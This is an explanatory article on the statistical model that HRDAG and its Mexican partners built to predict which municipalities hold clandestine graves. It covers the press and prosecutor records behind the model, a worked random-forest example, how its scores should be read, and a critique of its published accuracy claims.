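# The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's machine-learning model for predicting hidden graves in Mexico

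## Mexico's disappeared and the records of hidden graves

In 2017 the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a San Francisco organisation that applies statistics to human rights violations, built a statistical model with the Mexican non-profit Data Cívica and the Human Rights Program of the Universidad Iberoamericana in Mexico City. The model was designed to predict which Mexican municipalities contain clandestine graves (*fosas clandestinas*), illegal burial sites used to hide one or more bodies. Mexico then had 2,457 municipalities, the local units of government that English sources often call "counties". According to HRDAG's project page, *Mexico*, the aim was to find the counties with "the highest probability of unreported hidden graves", so that advocates could press the government to search there.

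To predict hidden graves, the model has to learn from graves that people have already found and recorded. Mexico has never had a complete public list of those graves, and the counts in the partial lists differ by thousands.

### The missing and the people who search for them

A disappeared person is someone taken by state agents, a criminal group or others who then conceal what happened. Disappearances on the present scale date from December 2006, when Felipe Calderón became president and began a military campaign against organised crime. *Violencia y terror* (González Núñez, Ruiz Reyes and colleagues, 2019), the Universidad Iberoamericana's study of the graves, cites World Bank data showing that the homicide rate rose from 7.8 per 100,000 people in 2007 to 22.6 in 2011. As Calderón's term ended in 2012, *The Washington Post* revealed a list of more than 25,000 missing people, leaked from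 the federal prosecutor's office.

When the model came out, the number of people missing since 2006 was almost 30,000, according to *Machine Learning Is Being Used to Uncover the Mass Graves* (Onuoha, 2017). By 20 November 2026 it was 130,758, according to *Acumula México más de 130 mil desaparecidos* (Zapién, 2026), which draws on a daily count by the firm TResearch.

That total was higher at the end of August, at more than 135,000, according to Aristegui Noticias' *'Hagámosles visibles'* (2026). Jiménez's *Mexico's Secretary of Governance Announces Group of Experts Will Analyze National Registry* (2026) reports that in October the government announced it had located 16,003 missing people, 6,939 of them through a new identity platform that links the national register of the disappeared to other databases. Some of the fall may therefore reflect people who were actually found. But AIthropology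 Lab's *Those who search, those who count* (2026) points out that a transaction in someone's name does not prove that the person is safe. It also describes a March 2026 review in which the government found administrative activity after the reported disappearance in 40,308 records and judged another 46,742 too incomplete to support a search. Officials have since asked outside specialists to audit the register.

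Even the higher totals are probably too low. A disappearance enters the register only if someone reports it and an official records the report. Data Cívica's *A quienes nos faltan*, a 2025 compendium of disappearance data, documents failures at both steps. Many families never go to the authorities, because they fear reprisals or don't trust them. Others report a disappearance, but officials don't record it. Lilia Jiménez Cazares, from Pátzcuaro in Michoacán, disappeared in 2013 at the age of 15. Her name first appeared in the July 2024 version of the register, after her mother joined a collective that helped her insist on a case file.

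To estimate the gap, Data Cívica used the national victimisation survey, in which interviewers ask a random sample of households whether an authority or a criminal group made any member disappear during the past year. The survey implies 59,394 such disappearances in 2023, while the register lists 31,892 for that year, including people who were later found. From 2012 to 2023, the survey estimates averaged about 2.7 times the register's figures. This ratio is rough because the survey's margin of error exceeds 10,000 people in some years, but the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval was consistently above the official figure. Data Cívica also found that 10,953 names in the August 2023 register were missing from the results of a government "census" that December.

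The law makes the state responsible for finding the missing, but relatives do much of the work. Data Cívica's *La Plataforma Ciudadana de Fosas Clandestinas revela inconsistencias y falta de transparencia* (2024) describes how these relatives, mostly mothers, sisters and daughters, put up posters, compile their own databases and follow leads on the ground. Guadalupe Aguilar's case suggests why they don't wait for the authorities. Her son Juan Jesús disappeared in Celaya, Guanajuato, in September 2017, and for more than four years officials told the family that there was no progress. In 2022 they informed her of a DNA match with remains that the authorities had recovered in October 2017, a month after he vanished, and had put, unidentified, in a common grave in the municipal cemetery. More than 72,000 bodies in Mexico's morgues were still unidentified in October 2026, according to ADN Sureste's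 *México registra 132 mil 844 personas desaparecidas* (2026).

Many relatives of the disappeared have organised search collectives to look for them or their graves. The work is dangerous. AIthropology Lab cites a count of at least 39 searchers murdered since 2010, including at least six in 2026. A collective with a few volunteers and no protection cannot search a whole state, so the model's developers hoped to help such groups narrow down where to look.

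Mexican law requires the federal prosecutor's office to keep a national register of common and clandestine graves, with help from state prosecutors. No public version existed in 2021, and in 2025 Data Cívica still listed the register among the office's unfinished duties. Alejandro Encinas, the human rights undersecretary in the administration that took office in December 2018, presented a tally of 222 graves from its first months as the first official effort of its kind. Until then, he said in Mexico News Daily's *337 bodies found in hidden graves since December*, the data "was always hidden or minimized". Researchers who wanted a list had to compile their own from newspaper reports and whatever prosecutors would release.

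### How a newspaper report becomes a record

The Iberoamericana's Human Rights Program began its press database in August 2015. González Núñez and colleagues explain the method in some detail, including the rules that determine which graves are recorded.

The researchers searched an online archive of national and local news for five combinations of words, such as "fosas clandestinas" (clandestine graves) and "masacre fosa" (massacre grave). They included "fosas comunes", the term for common graves where authorities lawfully bury unclaimed bodies, because reporters sometimes use it for clandestine graves. The searches covered 2007 to 2016 and produced 3,513 records of articles. The team left out radio reports.

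The researchers then checked that each article concerned a find in Mexico, within the period, and that the site was a clandestine grave. The grave had to contain the body or remains of at least one person, buried or half-buried, at a place of doubtful legality, and an authority or a private person had to have discovered it. For each article, the researchers entered the state and municipality, the year of the find, the outlet and date, and the number of graves. They recorded bodies and remains separately. They entered a report of five bodies or skeletons as five bodies, and scattered fragments that the reporter could not assign to a number of people as remains.

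Several articles often describe the same find, and they seldom agree. The team counted conservatively, using the smallest number of graves, bodies and remains that any article gave for a case. It did not add two finds together if they were so close in place, date and size that they might have been the same one. When articles placed a single grave in two neighbouring municipalities, the team counted it in only one. Such location errors are a problem because the model makes predictions for each municipality, and a grave recorded in the wrong one gives it incorrect data.

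Under the strictest rule, a case entered the final count only if the press had mentioned it at least three times, whether in different outlets or in the same outlet on different days. This removed 246 cases, including every one from 2007 and 2008. The researchers listed these cases in an annex and did not treat them as false. The final count for 2009 to 2014 was 390 graves, with 1,418 bodies and 5,786 remains, in 23 of Mexico's 32 states. González Núñez and colleagues warn that the other nine states may well have had graves too, which the press missed or mentioned fewer than three times.

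This caution makes the database fairly reliable where it records a grave, but much less reliable where it records none. A body found outside a city with several newspapers will easily get three press mentions, while one found in a remote municipality, or where reporters are afraid to write about it, may get one or none.

### What prosecutors disclosed

The second kind of record comes from freedom-of-information requests. The Mexican Commission for the Defence and Promotion of Human Rights, a non-governmental organisation, sent a first round of requests for the university's original study and began another in June 2017. It asked the prosecutors of all 32 states how many clandestine graves they had found since 1 December 2006, where and when they had found them, and how many bodies were in each.

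Twenty-one states supplied data, though some of it was incomplete. Nayarit and Oaxaca named municipalities without saying how many graves each had, so the researchers counted one grave in each as a minimum. Eight of the remaining eleven states replied that they had no record of any grave. San Luis Potosí asked what a clandestine grave was and, once told, did not answer. Guerrero, the state with the most graves in the press database for 2009 to 2014, classified its figures. But Guerrero and Querétaro, one of the eight states that reported no record, had already given figures to the National Human Rights Commission, a public body. A blank in the official data can therefore mean that a state found no graves, kept no count, or would not share its count with this applicant.

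Federal data were no easier to get. In March 2015, Article 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression and information, asked the federal prosecutor's office for its count of graves since 1960. By December 2017, after an appeal and a court ruling, Article 19 had received six inconsistent sets of figures.

Since September 2021 a website, the Plataforma Ciudadana de Fosas (Citizen Platform on Graves), has published press reports, state replies and federal replies side by side. Data Cívica gave its totals in August 2024, and Plataforma Ciudadana de Fosas' *Hallazgos Plataforma Ciudadana Fosas* adds 2023 and 2024:

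| Clandestine graves according to | From 2006 to 2022 or 2023 | In 2023 | In 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State prosecutors | 4,565 (to June 2023) | 665 | 786 |
| Press | 2,631 (to December 2022) | 421–462 | 585–618 |
| Federal prosecutor | 587 (to June 2023) | 76 | 18 |

The first column overlaps with the second for the two official sources, so the rows do not add up to grand totals. The press figures are ranges because some articles give different numbers for the same find.

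The lists differ in more than length, so the longest isn't necessarily the best. In the first column, state prosecutors reported 1,934 more graves than the press but 271 fewer bodies (6,253 against 6,524), even though their figures run six months longer. Newspapers plausibly miss small graves more often than large ones, and some prosecutors count sites without saying what was in them. Prosecutors reported the most graves in Sonora, with 750, followed by Veracruz and Tamaulipas. In the press count, Guerrero is first with 388 and Sonora third with 221, so a collective's choice of where to begin would depend on which list it used.

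The gaps in official records are not closing. Veracruz, which had the second-highest total in the prosecutors' figures to mid-2023, refused the request for 2023 and 2024 data, saying the matter was outside its jurisdiction. The press recorded 40 graves there in those two years. Durango's prosecutor claimed to have the data but sent links to files that were outdated or missing. Mexico City reported at least ten places with "illegal burials" for 2023 and no clandestine graves for 2024.

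The number of graves a state reports can also rise. Baja California was among the eight states that reported no record of any grave in 2017, when the press database already held four from there. For 2024 alone, its prosecutor reported 91. Some of that increase must reflect new violence or more searching, but the official figures don't show how much.

The model classifies municipalities only by whether they have at least one grave on record, so the totals matter less than they might seem to. Whether a site held three bodies or thirty makes no difference. Municipalities whose graves appear in neither kind of record are a much more serious problem, because the model has no direct way to distinguish them from municipalities without graves.

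### The three partners

The collaboration began with the press database. Patrick Ball, HRDAG's director of research, had used similar models to document abuses in countries from Guatemala to Syria. When he saw the university's data, he realized they could support predictions, and he soon invited Data Cívica to join, according to *Mapping Mexico's hidden graves* (Wade, 2017).

The Iberoamericana supplied the database of graves, and Jorge Ruiz Reyes, then a research assistant at its Human Rights Program, coordinated the research behind it. Data Cívica, where Mónica Meltis was project manager, used Mexico's public data to compile a social and demographic profile of every municipality. HRDAG combined the two in the model. In HRDAG's announcement, *Locating Hidden Graves in Mexico*, Ruiz called the model "a tool to the families that are searching", and Meltis spoke of helping relatives get closer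 to the truth.

That announcement, on 23 March 2017, presented first results from graves found in 2013 and 2014. In June the university and the Mexican Commission published the first edition of *Violencia y terror*, their study of the press and official records. A second set of predictions followed on 23 November. *New results for the identification of municipalities with clandestine graves in Mexico*, by Meltis, Ruiz and Ball, described the new model as more accurate and wider in scope. The citizen platform came in September 2021, when the partners had far more graves on record than the few hundred they had started with.

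## How the model scores a municipality

The model is a classifier. It starts with two groups of municipalities, those with a clandestine grave on record and those that almost certainly have none. It finds the characteristics that separate the groups and uses them to classify other municipalities. The press database supplied the first group. Nobody keeps a list of municipalities without graves, so the team had to choose the second group itself.

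### Three codes

According to Meltis and colleagues, the team coded a municipality as 1 if the press had reported at least one grave there. It coded 100 municipalities as 0 because it judged from the local context that the probability of a grave was close to zero. It coded the rest, which are most of Mexico's about 2,460 municipalities, as −1, meaning that nobody had reported a grave and the team had no firm view. The algorithm learns from the municipalities coded 1 or 0 and then scores the ones coded −1.

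The team left doubtful cases out of the training data instead of coding every municipality without a reported grave as 0. Coding them all as 0 would have been simpler, but municipalities with undiscovered graves would then have served as examples of places without graves, and the algorithm would have learned to give low scores to the kind of municipality it was meant to find. Leaving out the doubtful cases does make the scores depend on the team's judgment about 100 places.

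In its chapter of *Nuevas tecnologías en búsqueda forense* (2021), a handbook from the Argentine Forensic Anthropology Team (EAAF), Data Cívica acknowledges that nobody can be completely certain a municipality has no clandestine grave, and that municipalities incorrectly labeled 0 could make the estimates wrong. It suggests asking people with local knowledge to check the list and add or remove municipalities.

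Even if all 100 judgments are right, these municipalities are not typical of places without graves, because the team picked them for seeming very safe. Mexico presumably also has violent municipalities with no clandestine graves, for instance because killers there leave bodies in the open or take them elsewhere, but the training data contain no examples labelled as such. The algorithm therefore learns to distinguish places with graves from places that seem unusually safe, which is easier than distinguishing them from all places without graves.

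According to Price and colleagues, the team chose the assumed negatives based on the municipalities' social and geographic characteristics, and the model uses the same kinds of characteristics to make its predictions. The model may therefore partly reproduce the team's own idea of a safe municipality.

Each code applies to one year and one set of records, so a municipality can be a known positive in the prosecutors' data and unlabelled in the press data, or a known positive in 2014 and unlabelled in 2015. The first models used only press reports, and the November 2017 version added prosecutors' records. Later the team trained a separate model on each source for each year from 2009 to 2018, 20 models in all.

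The press database records the year a grave was found, so a score for 2015 measures how closely a municipality resembles those where graves were found in 2015, regardless of when the killers dug them. Data Cívica stresses in the EAAF chapter that the model estimates whether a municipality already has a grave that nobody has observed, and does not forecast future graves.

### The predictor variables

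The model needs a description of each municipality that does not depend on whether anyone has found a grave there. Price and colleagues put the number of predictor variables at 56. Ball named several of them to Porup (2017), in *Hunting for Mexico’s mass graves with machine learning*, and the blog Boing Boing quotes others from a profile of HRDAG by the journalist Katia Savchuk. Together with the examples in Data Cívica's chapter, they give a fair idea of the range:

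| Kind of variable | Examples |
|---|---|
| Geography | Border with the United States, coastline, share of land that is mountainous |
| Roads and settlement | Highways, length of dirt roads, share of territory that is urban |
| Population and schooling | Number of inhabitants, average years of schooling, share of teenagers in school, pupils' results |
| Local economy | Gross domestic product, municipal debt, tax revenue |
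| Crime and violence | Drug laboratories found, homicide investigations, registered disappearances |

Most of the data come from Mexico's national statistics institute. The homicide figures count investigations that prosecutors opened, and the disappearance figures come from the government's register as of April 2018. Both leave out crimes that nobody reported or recorded, so a municipality where families are afraid to go to the authorities may get a misleadingly low score.

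Crime data depend partly on people's willingness to talk to prosecutors, which is one reason to include variables with no obvious link to violence, such as kilometres of highway. If graves tend to turn up in municipalities with a certain combination of roads, terrain and schooling, the model can identify other municipalities with that combination even where the crime data are poor.

The variables work as signs of similarity, not as causes. Poor exam results, for example, don't lead anyone to bury a body in secret. A variable is useful if it helps separate the known positives from the assumed negatives, and it can do so for several reasons at once. A highway may make it easier for killers to move bodies. It may also run through larger towns, which have more of everything, or make it easier for reporters to reach the site. The algorithm cannot distinguish these explanations. The last is a problem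 because a variable that predicts where journalists report graves will raise the scores of places that are easy to report from.

Data Cívica's published list of variables is incomplete, ending with "among many others". Meltis and colleagues give neither the number of trees in the model nor the number of known positives for each year. The number of known positives matters most for interpreting the scores, because what a score means depends on the mix of cases in the training data. In its first announcement, HRDAG referred readers to a separate post by Ball for the technical details.

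### From one tree to a forest

The algorithm is a random forest, which combines many decision trees. A decision tree divides cases by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a municipality has a highway. At each step, the algorithm tries the available variables and possible cut-off points and keeps the test that best separates the 1s from the 0s. It then repeats this within each resulting group until every group contains only 1s or only 0s, or is too small to divide.

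In an invented example, municipalities A, B and C are known positives; D, E and F are assumed negatives; and X is unlabelled.

| Municipality | Code | Homicide cases per 100,000 people | Highway | Coast | Average years of schooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 40 | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| B | 1 | 28 | Yes | No | 7 |
| C | 1 | 22 | No | Yes | 8 |
| D | 0 | 4 | No | No | 6 |
| E | 0 | 6 | Yes | No | 10 |
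| F | 0 | 9 | No | No | 8 |
| X | −1 | 20 | Yes | No | 8 |

The algorithm builds each tree from a random selection of the labelled municipalities and a random selection of the variables. In this example, each of three trees uses five municipalities and two variables:

| Tree | Municipalities used | Variables available | Resulting rule | Class of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, C, D, E, F | Homicide, schooling | 1 if there are more than 15.5 homicide cases per 100,000; otherwise 0 | 1 |
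| 2 | A, B, D, E, F | Highway, schooling | 1 if there is a highway and average schooling is below 9.5 years; otherwise 0 | 1 |
| 3 | A, C, D, E, F | Coast, highway | 1 if the municipality is on the coast; otherwise 0 | 0 |

The algorithm finds Tree 2's two tests in a typical way. The Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of positives. It ranges from 0 for a pure group to 0.5 for one that is half positive and half negative. Tree 2 starts with two positives among five municipalities, so the impurity is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. Dividing them by highway puts A, B and E in one group (impurity 0.44) and D and F in the other (impurity 0). The average impurity, weighted by group size, is then 0.27. The best division by schooling would lower it only to 0.40, so the algorithm splits by highway first. It then separates E from A and B with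 a cut at 9.5 years of schooling, halfway between A's 9 and E's 10.

The odd rule about schooling rests on a single municipality, and individual trees contain many such accidents. Tree 3 makes a worse mistake. Its random selection left out B, the only known positive away from the coast, so its result depends on whether a municipality is on the coast, and it would classify B as 0. Tree 2, built without C, misclassifies C. The majority of the three trees still classifies all six labelled municipalities correctly, because the trees make different mistakes. Cases and variables are selected at random to produce this variety. If every tree used the same ones, they would all make the same errors, and combining them would not improve the result.

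For X, two trees give 1 and one gives 0, so its score is 2/3, or 0.67.

A real forest usually has hundreds of trees. The standard algorithm trains each tree on cases drawn at random with replacement, so some municipalities appear more than once and about a third don't appear at all. For every test in a tree, it also draws a new handful of variables, commonly the square root of the total, which would be about seven out of 56. Price and colleagues say they chose the method because it is simple, copes with missing values and avoids overfitting. An overfitted model matches its training cases so closely, including their chance features, that it fails on new ones. The team trains the forest on a random half of the labelled municipalities and tests it on the other half.

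### What a score means

The partners have described the result in three ways. Meltis and colleagues call it the probability that a municipality has clandestine graves. Price and colleagues more carefully call it a score "similar to a probability". In the EAAF chapter, Data Cívica calls it the probability that a municipality belongs in class 1, given its characteristics, but then equates this with the existence of a grave.

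The toy example shows why a score is not the probability that a municipality has a hidden grave. X scored 0.67 because two of the three trees placed it with the known positives rather than the assumed negatives. That calculation does not depend on how many unlabelled municipalities have graves. If few do, a fair number of the unlabelled municipalities that resemble the known positives will have none.

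Bayes' rule gives the size of the correction. The figures in this example are invented because the real ones are unknown. Suppose the team trains the model on equal numbers of positives and negatives, and a municipality scores 0.9. Among cases like those in the training data, the odds that it has a grave are 9 to 1. Because the two groups were the same size, this means the municipality's profile is nine times as common among positives as among negatives. Now suppose that only one in ten unlabelled municipalities has a grave, so the odds before considering the profile are 1 to 9. Multiplying 9/1 by 1/9 gives odds of 1 to 1, or a probability of 50%.

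In general:

Corrected odds = odds from the score × (negatives ÷ positives in training) × (municipalities with graves ÷ municipalities without graves among the unlabelled)

With equal training groups, the correction works out as follows:

| Score | If 1 in 10 unlabelled municipalities has a grave | If 3 in 10 do | If 5 in 10 do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 14% | 39% | 60% |
| 0.80 | 31% | 63% | 80% |
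| 0.90 | 50% | 79% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 68% | 89% | 95% |

The meaning of a score also depends on the ratio of known positives to assumed negatives in the training data. If one in ten unlabelled municipalities had a grave, a score of 0.9 would correspond to a 33% chance of a grave with 200 known positives and 100 assumed negatives, and a 67% chance with 50 known positives and 100 assumed negatives. The number of known positives changes from year to year as people find and report graves. If it grows while the number of assumed negatives stays about the same, a municipality's score can rise even though nothing there has changed.

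A municipality with a high score and no reported grave may have no grave at all. At a corrected probability of 50%, this is as likely as there being one. Meltis and colleagues leave out this possibility when they write that the existence of such municipalities "necessarily means one of two things": someone has already found graves there that are missing from the database, or the graves are still undiscovered. On its project page, HRDAG writes more cautiously that a high score without a known grave "suggests that a more intensive search might find one".

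The correction rests on strong assumptions. It requires knowing the share of unlabelled municipalities that have graves, which is close to what the project set out to discover. It also assumes that scores are accurate for the mix of cases in the training data, so that nine in ten such cases with a score of 0.9 are positives. Random forests don't guarantee this, because the score is the share of trees that agree on a class, which can be systematically higher or lower than the true frequency.

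Another assumption is that the assumed negatives resemble the unlabelled municipalities without graves. They probably don't, because the team chose them for being exceptionally safe. Suppose 200 of 2,000 unlabelled municipalities have graves, and 18% of municipalities with graves score about 0.9, compared with 2% of the assumed negatives. If the other 1,800 municipalities were like the assumed negatives, 36 of them would reach that score, alongside 36 with graves, which gives the same 50% probability as before. But if ordinary grave-free municipalities are more violent than the chosen 100, and 6% of them score about 0.9, there will be 108 false alarms alongside the same 36 municipalities with graves, and the probability falls to 25%.

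The known positives must also resemble the places whose graves nobody has reported. *Machine Learning, Biased Models, and Finding the Truth* (Shein 2018) summarises a 2018 talk in which Ball said that models are good at predicting things similar to their training data, and that when those data don't represent the population of interest, a model is likely to reproduce the bias. He made the second point about predictive policing, but it applies equally to graves. If the press mostly reports graves near cities, the model will give low scores to remote municipalities even if they contain graves. Data Cívica's chapter describes a similar problem over time. If killers who had used rural municipalities moved to large urban areas, a model trained on the older graves would miss the new ones.

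For many purposes, the ranking of municipalities is enough. A search collective that can visit five this year, for example, needs to know which five to choose. The correction for how common graves are may turn scores of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8 into 68%, 50% and 31%, but it keeps the municipalities in the same order because it multiplies all their odds by the same number. The ranking can therefore be useful even if nobody knows the true share of municipalities with graves.

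Reporting bias changes the ranking because it lowers some municipalities' scores more than others. The ranking also depends on the model. For 2016, the model that used press reports scored Mazatlán in Sinaloa at 93% and Atolinga in Zacatecas at 85%. The model that added official records reversed their order, scoring Mazatlán at 78% and Atolinga at 91%. Meltis and colleagues therefore recommended paying special attention to municipalities that scored high in both. This is a sensible precaution against the quirks of a single source, but agreement between the models is not independent confirmation because both use the press reports. A collective also can't tell from a ranking alone how far down the list is worth searching, because that depends on the actual probabilities.

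## What the accuracy tests showed

In its March 2017 announcement, HRDAG wrote that the model predicts with "perfect precision" whether people will discover a clandestine grave in a municipality. The perfect result came only from testing whether the model correctly sorts municipalities the team had already labelled. The claim could also mean that the model finds graves missing from its data, or that it forecasts where people will find graves in future, but each of these needs its own test.

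### Sorting the labelled municipalities

For 2013 and 2014, Ball ran 500 tests, each using a different random half of the labelled municipalities to train the model and the other half to test it. The model produced no false positives or false negatives.

An overfitted model would probably have failed this test, so the result is evidence that the variables separate the two groups. But Ball cautioned that the groups were very different. If every known positive had more than 20 homicide cases per 100,000 people and every assumed negative had fewer than 10, the rule "more than 15 means a grave" would also get a perfect result, with one variable and no machine learning. The rule would be much less reliable for municipalities with 10 to 20 cases, which belong to neither group. The test leaves out uncertain municipalities like these, where searchers most need help.

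In these tests, a false positive is a municipality that was assumed to have no graves but that the model classified as having one. An unlabelled municipality can't count as a false positive, even if its score is wrong, because there is no known answer to check the score against.

The 500 repetitions all reused the same 100 municipalities assumed to have no graves, so they don't make the test 500 times larger. By a common statistical rule of thumb, a test with no errors in 100 cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, the model would wrongly flag about 60 of 2,000 municipalities without graves, even if they were as easy to classify as the 100 the team chose.

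The positive group was probably smaller still. González Núñez and colleagues count 47 press-reported graves in 2013, some of them in the same municipality. If the model used that count, each test half contained at most about two dozen known positives.

Splitting the data randomly in half also tends to put municipalities from the same state in both the training and the test data, so the model can do well partly by using regional patterns. This could matter a lot for 2016, when all 150 graves in the press count were in five states. Leaving each state out of the training data in turn and testing the model on it would be a harder test, and closer to the task of finding graves where the press has reported none.

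### Did data from 2013 predict graves found in 2014?

Onuoha, writing for the news site Quartz, described a more impressive result, in which the model used data from 2013 to identify with 100% accuracy the counties where people found graves in 2014. HRDAG's page *Machine learning is being used to uncover the mass graves of Mexico’s missing* quotes the passage without correcting it.

Judging by the team's own accounts, the perfect result probably came from tests within each year and was not a forecast. Ball described splitting each year's data at random, and Meltis and colleagues describe the same procedure for 2015 and 2016. In its announcement, HRDAG mentions data from 2013 and 2014 but reports no test of one year against the other. It does say that graves "will be discovered", which may explain why the result was taken for a forecast.

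Even a perfect result from one year to the next would not necessarily show that the model could predict graves in new places. Highways, mountains and schooling change little in a year, so a municipality with graves in both 2013 and 2014 would look almost the same in the training and test data. The model could classify it correctly by matching it to its own earlier record. A fairer test of forecasting would count only municipalities with no graves on record before the test year.

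HRDAG announced that it would next map the graves of 2016, retest the model and use the predictions to identify hidden graves in 2017. The results published that November instead cover 2015 and 2016. They come from another test that split the data into random halves, and from a comparison with prosecutors' records from the same years.

### The figure of 355

For 2015, the team ran 1,000 iterations using press data. Meltis and colleagues present the results in a chart of "positive predictive value", but their explanation describes a different measure, recall. The two are easy to confuse because both start from the positives that the model gets right:

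Positive predictive value = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

Recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

Suppose the test half contains 20 municipalities with reported graves, and the model flags 14 of them and no others. Its positive predictive value is 14/14, or 100%, because every municipality it flagged has a reported grave. Its recall is 14/20, or 70%, because it missed six.

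Meltis and colleagues describe their measure as how often the model correctly identifies municipalities with previously observed graves, which is recall. Their results also support this reading, because they report no false positives. The positive predictive value must therefore have been 100% in every iteration in which the model flagged anything, and a chart of it would show a single bar.

They also write that the model correctly predicted the municipalities coded 1 "355 times" in the thousand iterations. The most natural interpretation is that it identified every held-out municipality coded 1 in 355 iterations and missed at least one in the other 645. They add that it classified municipalities with graves correctly more than half the time. If that interpretation is right, the 2015 model was good but not perfect. HRDAG says on its project page that "for many years" the model predicts perfectly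 where people find graves, but 2015 doesn't seem to be one of them.

In some iterations, the model missed municipalities with reported graves because they looked more like the assumed negatives than like the other known positives. It would also give low scores to similar unlabelled municipalities, and a searcher who relied on it would pass them over.

### Confirmation from prosecutors' records

The team could better test whether the model can find missing graves once it obtained prosecutors' records for 2015 and 2016. The first model had used only press reports, so the team could check whether prosecutors had recorded graves in municipalities that scored high but had none in the press data. Meltis and colleagues write that "we proved that our model works" and name three municipalities where prosecutors had recorded such graves: Lázaro Cárdenas in Michoacán, San Fernando in Tamaulipas and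 Nogales in Sonora. The first two had scored above 80%.

The confirmations are evidence for the model because it had not used those records. But two of the three municipalities were already known. San Fernando was the site of some of Mexico's most notorious mass graves, and all the bodies in the press count for Tamaulipas from 2009 to 2016 were found there in 2011. The 2015 model treated San Fernando as unlabelled because each year was coded separately.

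González Núñez and colleagues list press reports of a grave in Lázaro Cárdenas in 2015, with four bodies, and another in 2016. The three-mention rule had kept both out of the final count. The model therefore did find something missing from its training data, but the university's researchers already had a report of it.

Three successes also mean little without the number of attempts. Meltis and colleagues say that "several" municipalities were confirmed, but not how many high-scoring ones were checked. Three out of five would be impressive, but three out of 20 would be only 15%. According to visionscarto's *Mexico, country of 2,000 clandestine graves*, a team of journalists found that people had discovered graves in about the same share of all municipalities, one in seven, between 2006 and 2016. The share for a single year would be lower, so 15% might beat chance, but not by enough to prove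 that the model works.

Chance is a weak baseline, because anyone looking for graves would start with the most violent places. The model needs to do better than a list of municipalities ranked by homicides, but the team published no such comparison. San Fernando would have been easy to find with such a list. González Núñez and colleagues cite a homicide rate of 311 per 100,000 people there in 2011, almost 14 times the national rate. A list of municipalities with graves in earlier years would also have included it.

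Comparing the model with a ranking by homicide rate would be simple. For each year, researchers could take the 50 unlabelled municipalities with the highest model scores and the 50 with the most homicides per person, and count how many in each group have graves in the prosecutors' records. If the high-scoring group has clearly more, the model's other variables are improving its predictions. If the numbers are similar, a collective could use the homicide list and understand exactly why each place was on it.

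### High scores without a reported grave

Apatzingán in Michoacán had the highest score of all for 2015, at 93%, yet neither the press data nor the prosecutors' records showed a grave there that year. Other high-scoring municipalities also remained unconfirmed. Before treating them as mistakes, it helps to check what the state prosecutors had supplied and which press reports the university had left out:

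| Municipality | Published score | Records that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Apatzingán, Michoacán | 93% for 2015; over 87% for 2016 | State prosecutor supplied data |
| Cuauhtémoc, Chihuahua | High for 2015; over 82% for 2016 | State prosecutor sent no data; press reports from 2011 and 2014 left out |
| Ahome, Sinaloa | High for 2015 | State prosecutor's data arrived only in November 2017 |
| González and Altamira, Tamaulipas | Over 75% for 2016 | State prosecutor supplied data |
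| Asunción Cacalotepec, Oaxaca | Over 75% for 2016 | State prosecutor supplied data |
| Pueblo Nuevo, Durango | Over 75% for 2016 | State prosecutor supplied data; press reports from 2009 and 2010 left out |
| Españita, Tlaxcala | 75% for 2016 with press data; 92% with official data added | State prosecutor reported three graves in the whole state since 2006 |

The blank for Cuauhtémoc is weak evidence that no graves were found there, because Chihuahua's prosecutor offered to let people consult the records at its offices but never sent them. Apatzingán's blank is stronger evidence, since Michoacán's prosecutor responded and reported 69 graves across the state.

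Mazatlán, in Sinaloa, also scored high for 2016. González Núñez and colleagues list press reports of bodies in clandestine graves there in every year from 2013 to 2016, but too few in any year to meet the three-mention threshold, so the prediction looked unconfirmed even though it was right.

Meltis and colleagues call the 2015 list, which includes Apatzingán, Cuauhtémoc and Ahome, "unsurprising" because these places are so violent. Their violence makes the predictions plausible, but a homicide ranking might have produced the same ones. Españita, in Tlaxcala, would be a more revealing test, because few people would expect a grave there given the state's record.

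According to Savchuk's profile, as quoted by Boing Boing, 13 municipalities had a score of at least 65% for 2016 but no grave reported by the press or local officials. They included Apatzingán, González, Altamira and Pueblo Nuevo. People kept finding graves in the same states. For 2023 and 2024, Plataforma Ciudadana de Fosas counts 41 press-reported graves in Tamaulipas, 34 in Michoacán and four in Durango, but these state totals don't establish whether any were in the four named municipalities. The platform also reports that Sonora's prosecutor recorded 32 graves in 2023 in Nogales, one of the three earlier confirmations. That was the third-highest number for any municipality that year.

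HRDAG treats a high score in a municipality with no known grave as a reason to search harder, and it counts a later find as confirmation that the model works. This is reasonable for a single municipality. Suppose the chance of a grave is 90% and a search would find an existing grave half the time. After an unsuccessful search, the chance is still 82%. If the search would find an existing grave only one time in ten, the chance is still 89%. An unsuccessful search of a large municipality is therefore weak evidence against a high score.

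If HRDAG's rule were applied to every municipality, successes would count for the model but nothing would count against it. Testing the predictions as a group is stricter. If the 13 scores were true probabilities of at least 65%, at least eight or nine of those municipalities should have graves. Suppose each has exactly a 65% chance, independently of the others, and searchers visit all 13. If a search finds an existing grave half the time, the chance of finding nothing anywhere is 0.675¹³, or about 0.6%, so 13 failures would be strong evidence that the scores were too high. If a search finds an existing grave only one time in ten, that chance rises to 42%, and 13 failures would be weak evidence.

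Searchers would also have to visit some low-scoring municipalities. If they search only high-scoring ones, they will find graves only there, and the model will look accurate even if it isn't.

In *Assessing geospatial models to explain the occurrence of clandestine graves in Mexico*, Silván-Cárdenas, Alegre-Mondragón and Silva-Arias (2024) later used a measure that doesn't require a list of municipalities without graves. They adapted the ROC curve, which normally plots a model's recall against its false-positive rate, by replacing the false-positive rate with the fraction of the area that the model flags. A model does well if it captures most known graves while flagging little land. However, the known graves come from incomplete records.

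### When reporting bias reverses the ranking

The press database contains a grave only if one exists and someone reports it. For any municipality:

Chance of a reported grave = chance of a grave × chance that someone reports it if it exists

A model trained on press reports learns about the left side of this equation, but searchers want to know the chance of a grave. Whether the two give the same ranking depends on how much reporting varies between places. In this invented example, municipality A is always twice as likely as municipality B to have a grave:

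| Situation | Municipality | Chance of a grave | Chance of a report if there is one | Chance of a reported grave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal reporting | A | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Equal reporting | B | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Reporters avoid A | A | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| Reporters avoid B less | B | 30% | 80% | 24% |

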